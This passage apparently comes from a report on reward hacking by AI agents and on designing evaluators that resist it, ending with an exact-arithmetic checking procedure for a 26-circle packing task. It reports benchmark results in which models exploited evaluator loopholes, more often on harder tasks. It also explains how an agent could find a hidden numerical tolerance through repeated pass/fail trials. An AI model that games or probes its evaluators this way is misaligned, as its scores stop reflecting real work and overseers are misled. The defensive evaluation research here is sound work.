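*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how such precautions affect agents' behaviour. Thirteen models worked on data and programming tasks, first in an ordinary environment and then in one with stricter output formats, protected evaluation files, more checks of intermediate steps and less access to files. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. This is good evidence that closing loopholes need not make honest work harder, though the tasks didn't test numerical tolerances.

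An evaluator that looks safe on easy tasks may not be safe on hard ones. When Thaman made the honest solutions take more work but left the loopholes unchanged, every model's exploit rate rose. Two Claude models that had never used an exploit on the standard tasks did so in 1.2 and 1.8 per cent of the harder ones.

### Public evaluators and instructions

Bianchi and colleagues argue that evaluators must be public because agents optimise so aggressively against them. Anyone can then reproduce a score, and agents expose numerical faults that the designers can fix. Google Cloud, by contrast, tells AlphaEvolve users to put the scoring code in a file that the model can't see.

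Hiding the evaluator's code makes a tolerance harder to notice but doesn't remove it. A solver can use the tolerance without anyone knowing that it exists, and an agent that learns only whether a packing passed can work it out by trying different overlaps. If the tolerance is somewhere between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-3}$, the agent can find it to within about 2 per cent in ten attempts by halving the range of possible exponents each time.

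Keeping an evaluator secret helps most when it has weaknesses that its designer can't remove. If the check is exact, an agent that reads the code finds nothing to exploit, so the designer can publish it safely. For GPU programs and language models, a good compromise is to publish the evaluator's code and keep the test inputs secret.

Telling an agent not to cheat is a weak substitute for a better evaluator. The warning in *BaitBench* lowered the rate of reward hacking only slightly, and Prasad and colleagues cite earlier findings that such prompts work only in narrow settings. Stating the exact rule is still worthwhile, since an agent can't respect a constraint it has misunderstood, but the evaluator has to enforce the rule.

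### A specification for 26 circles

The following evaluator combines repair, exact arithmetic and a separate final check. It measures lengths in units of $10^{-12}$, so the sides of the square have length $D = 10^{12}$.

1. Run the candidate program in its own process with a time limit, and have it return its answer as plain text. Accept only 26 rows of three finite numbers, with every centre inside the square and every radius positive.
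2. Convert the numbers to integers $X_i$, $Y_i$ and $R_i$. Round the coordinates to the nearest unit and the radii down.
3. Measure and save the residuals. For each circle, calculate how far it sticks out through a wall. For each pair, calculate the overlap
$$R_i + R_j - \left\lfloor \sqrt{(X_i - X_j)^2 + (Y_i - Y_j)^2} \right\rfloor,$$
where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Let $c$ be the largest distance by which a circle sticks out or half the largest overlap, rounded up, whichever is greater. If there are no violations, $c$ is zero. Subtract $c$ from every radius.
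5. Add up the new radii, divide by $D$ and return the result to the search. If any radius is now zero or less, keep the score as guidance but mark the packing as invalid.
6. Before accepting a record, have a second, separately written program read the saved integers. Using the repaired radii and zero tolerance, it tests all 104 wall conditions and the squared overlap condition for each of the 325 pairs, then adds up the radii again.
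7. Require a new record to beat the old one by at least $10^{-9}$, and make sure that the old one has passed the same check.
8. Publish both programs, the coordinates of the record packing, the residuals from before the repair and the number of attempts.

Accepting only plain text in step 1 keeps out objects such as the list with a false length. Step 5 gives the search a score even for a packing with overlaps, so the search still gets feedback when the strict check would reject the packing. A failure in step 6 would point to a mistake in the evaluator, because every valid packing from step 5 should pass.

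Converting to integers and repairing the rounding errors lowers a strictly feasible packing's score by less than two units per circle, or about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ in total. That is a twentieth of the minimum improvement and about a thousandth of the margin between ThetaEvolve's strict packing and ShinkaEvolve's repaired one.

The designer should test the evaluator with known cases before the first run. The best-known packing should keep its score, apart from rounding. It should also get the same score with half a millionth added to every radius, because step 4 subtracts the 500,000 units added to each one. If the program also stretches the layout to use a full millionth at every wall and contact, the score rises by 15.6 millionths before the repair and falls by 26 millionths during it, so it should end up about 10 millionths lower.
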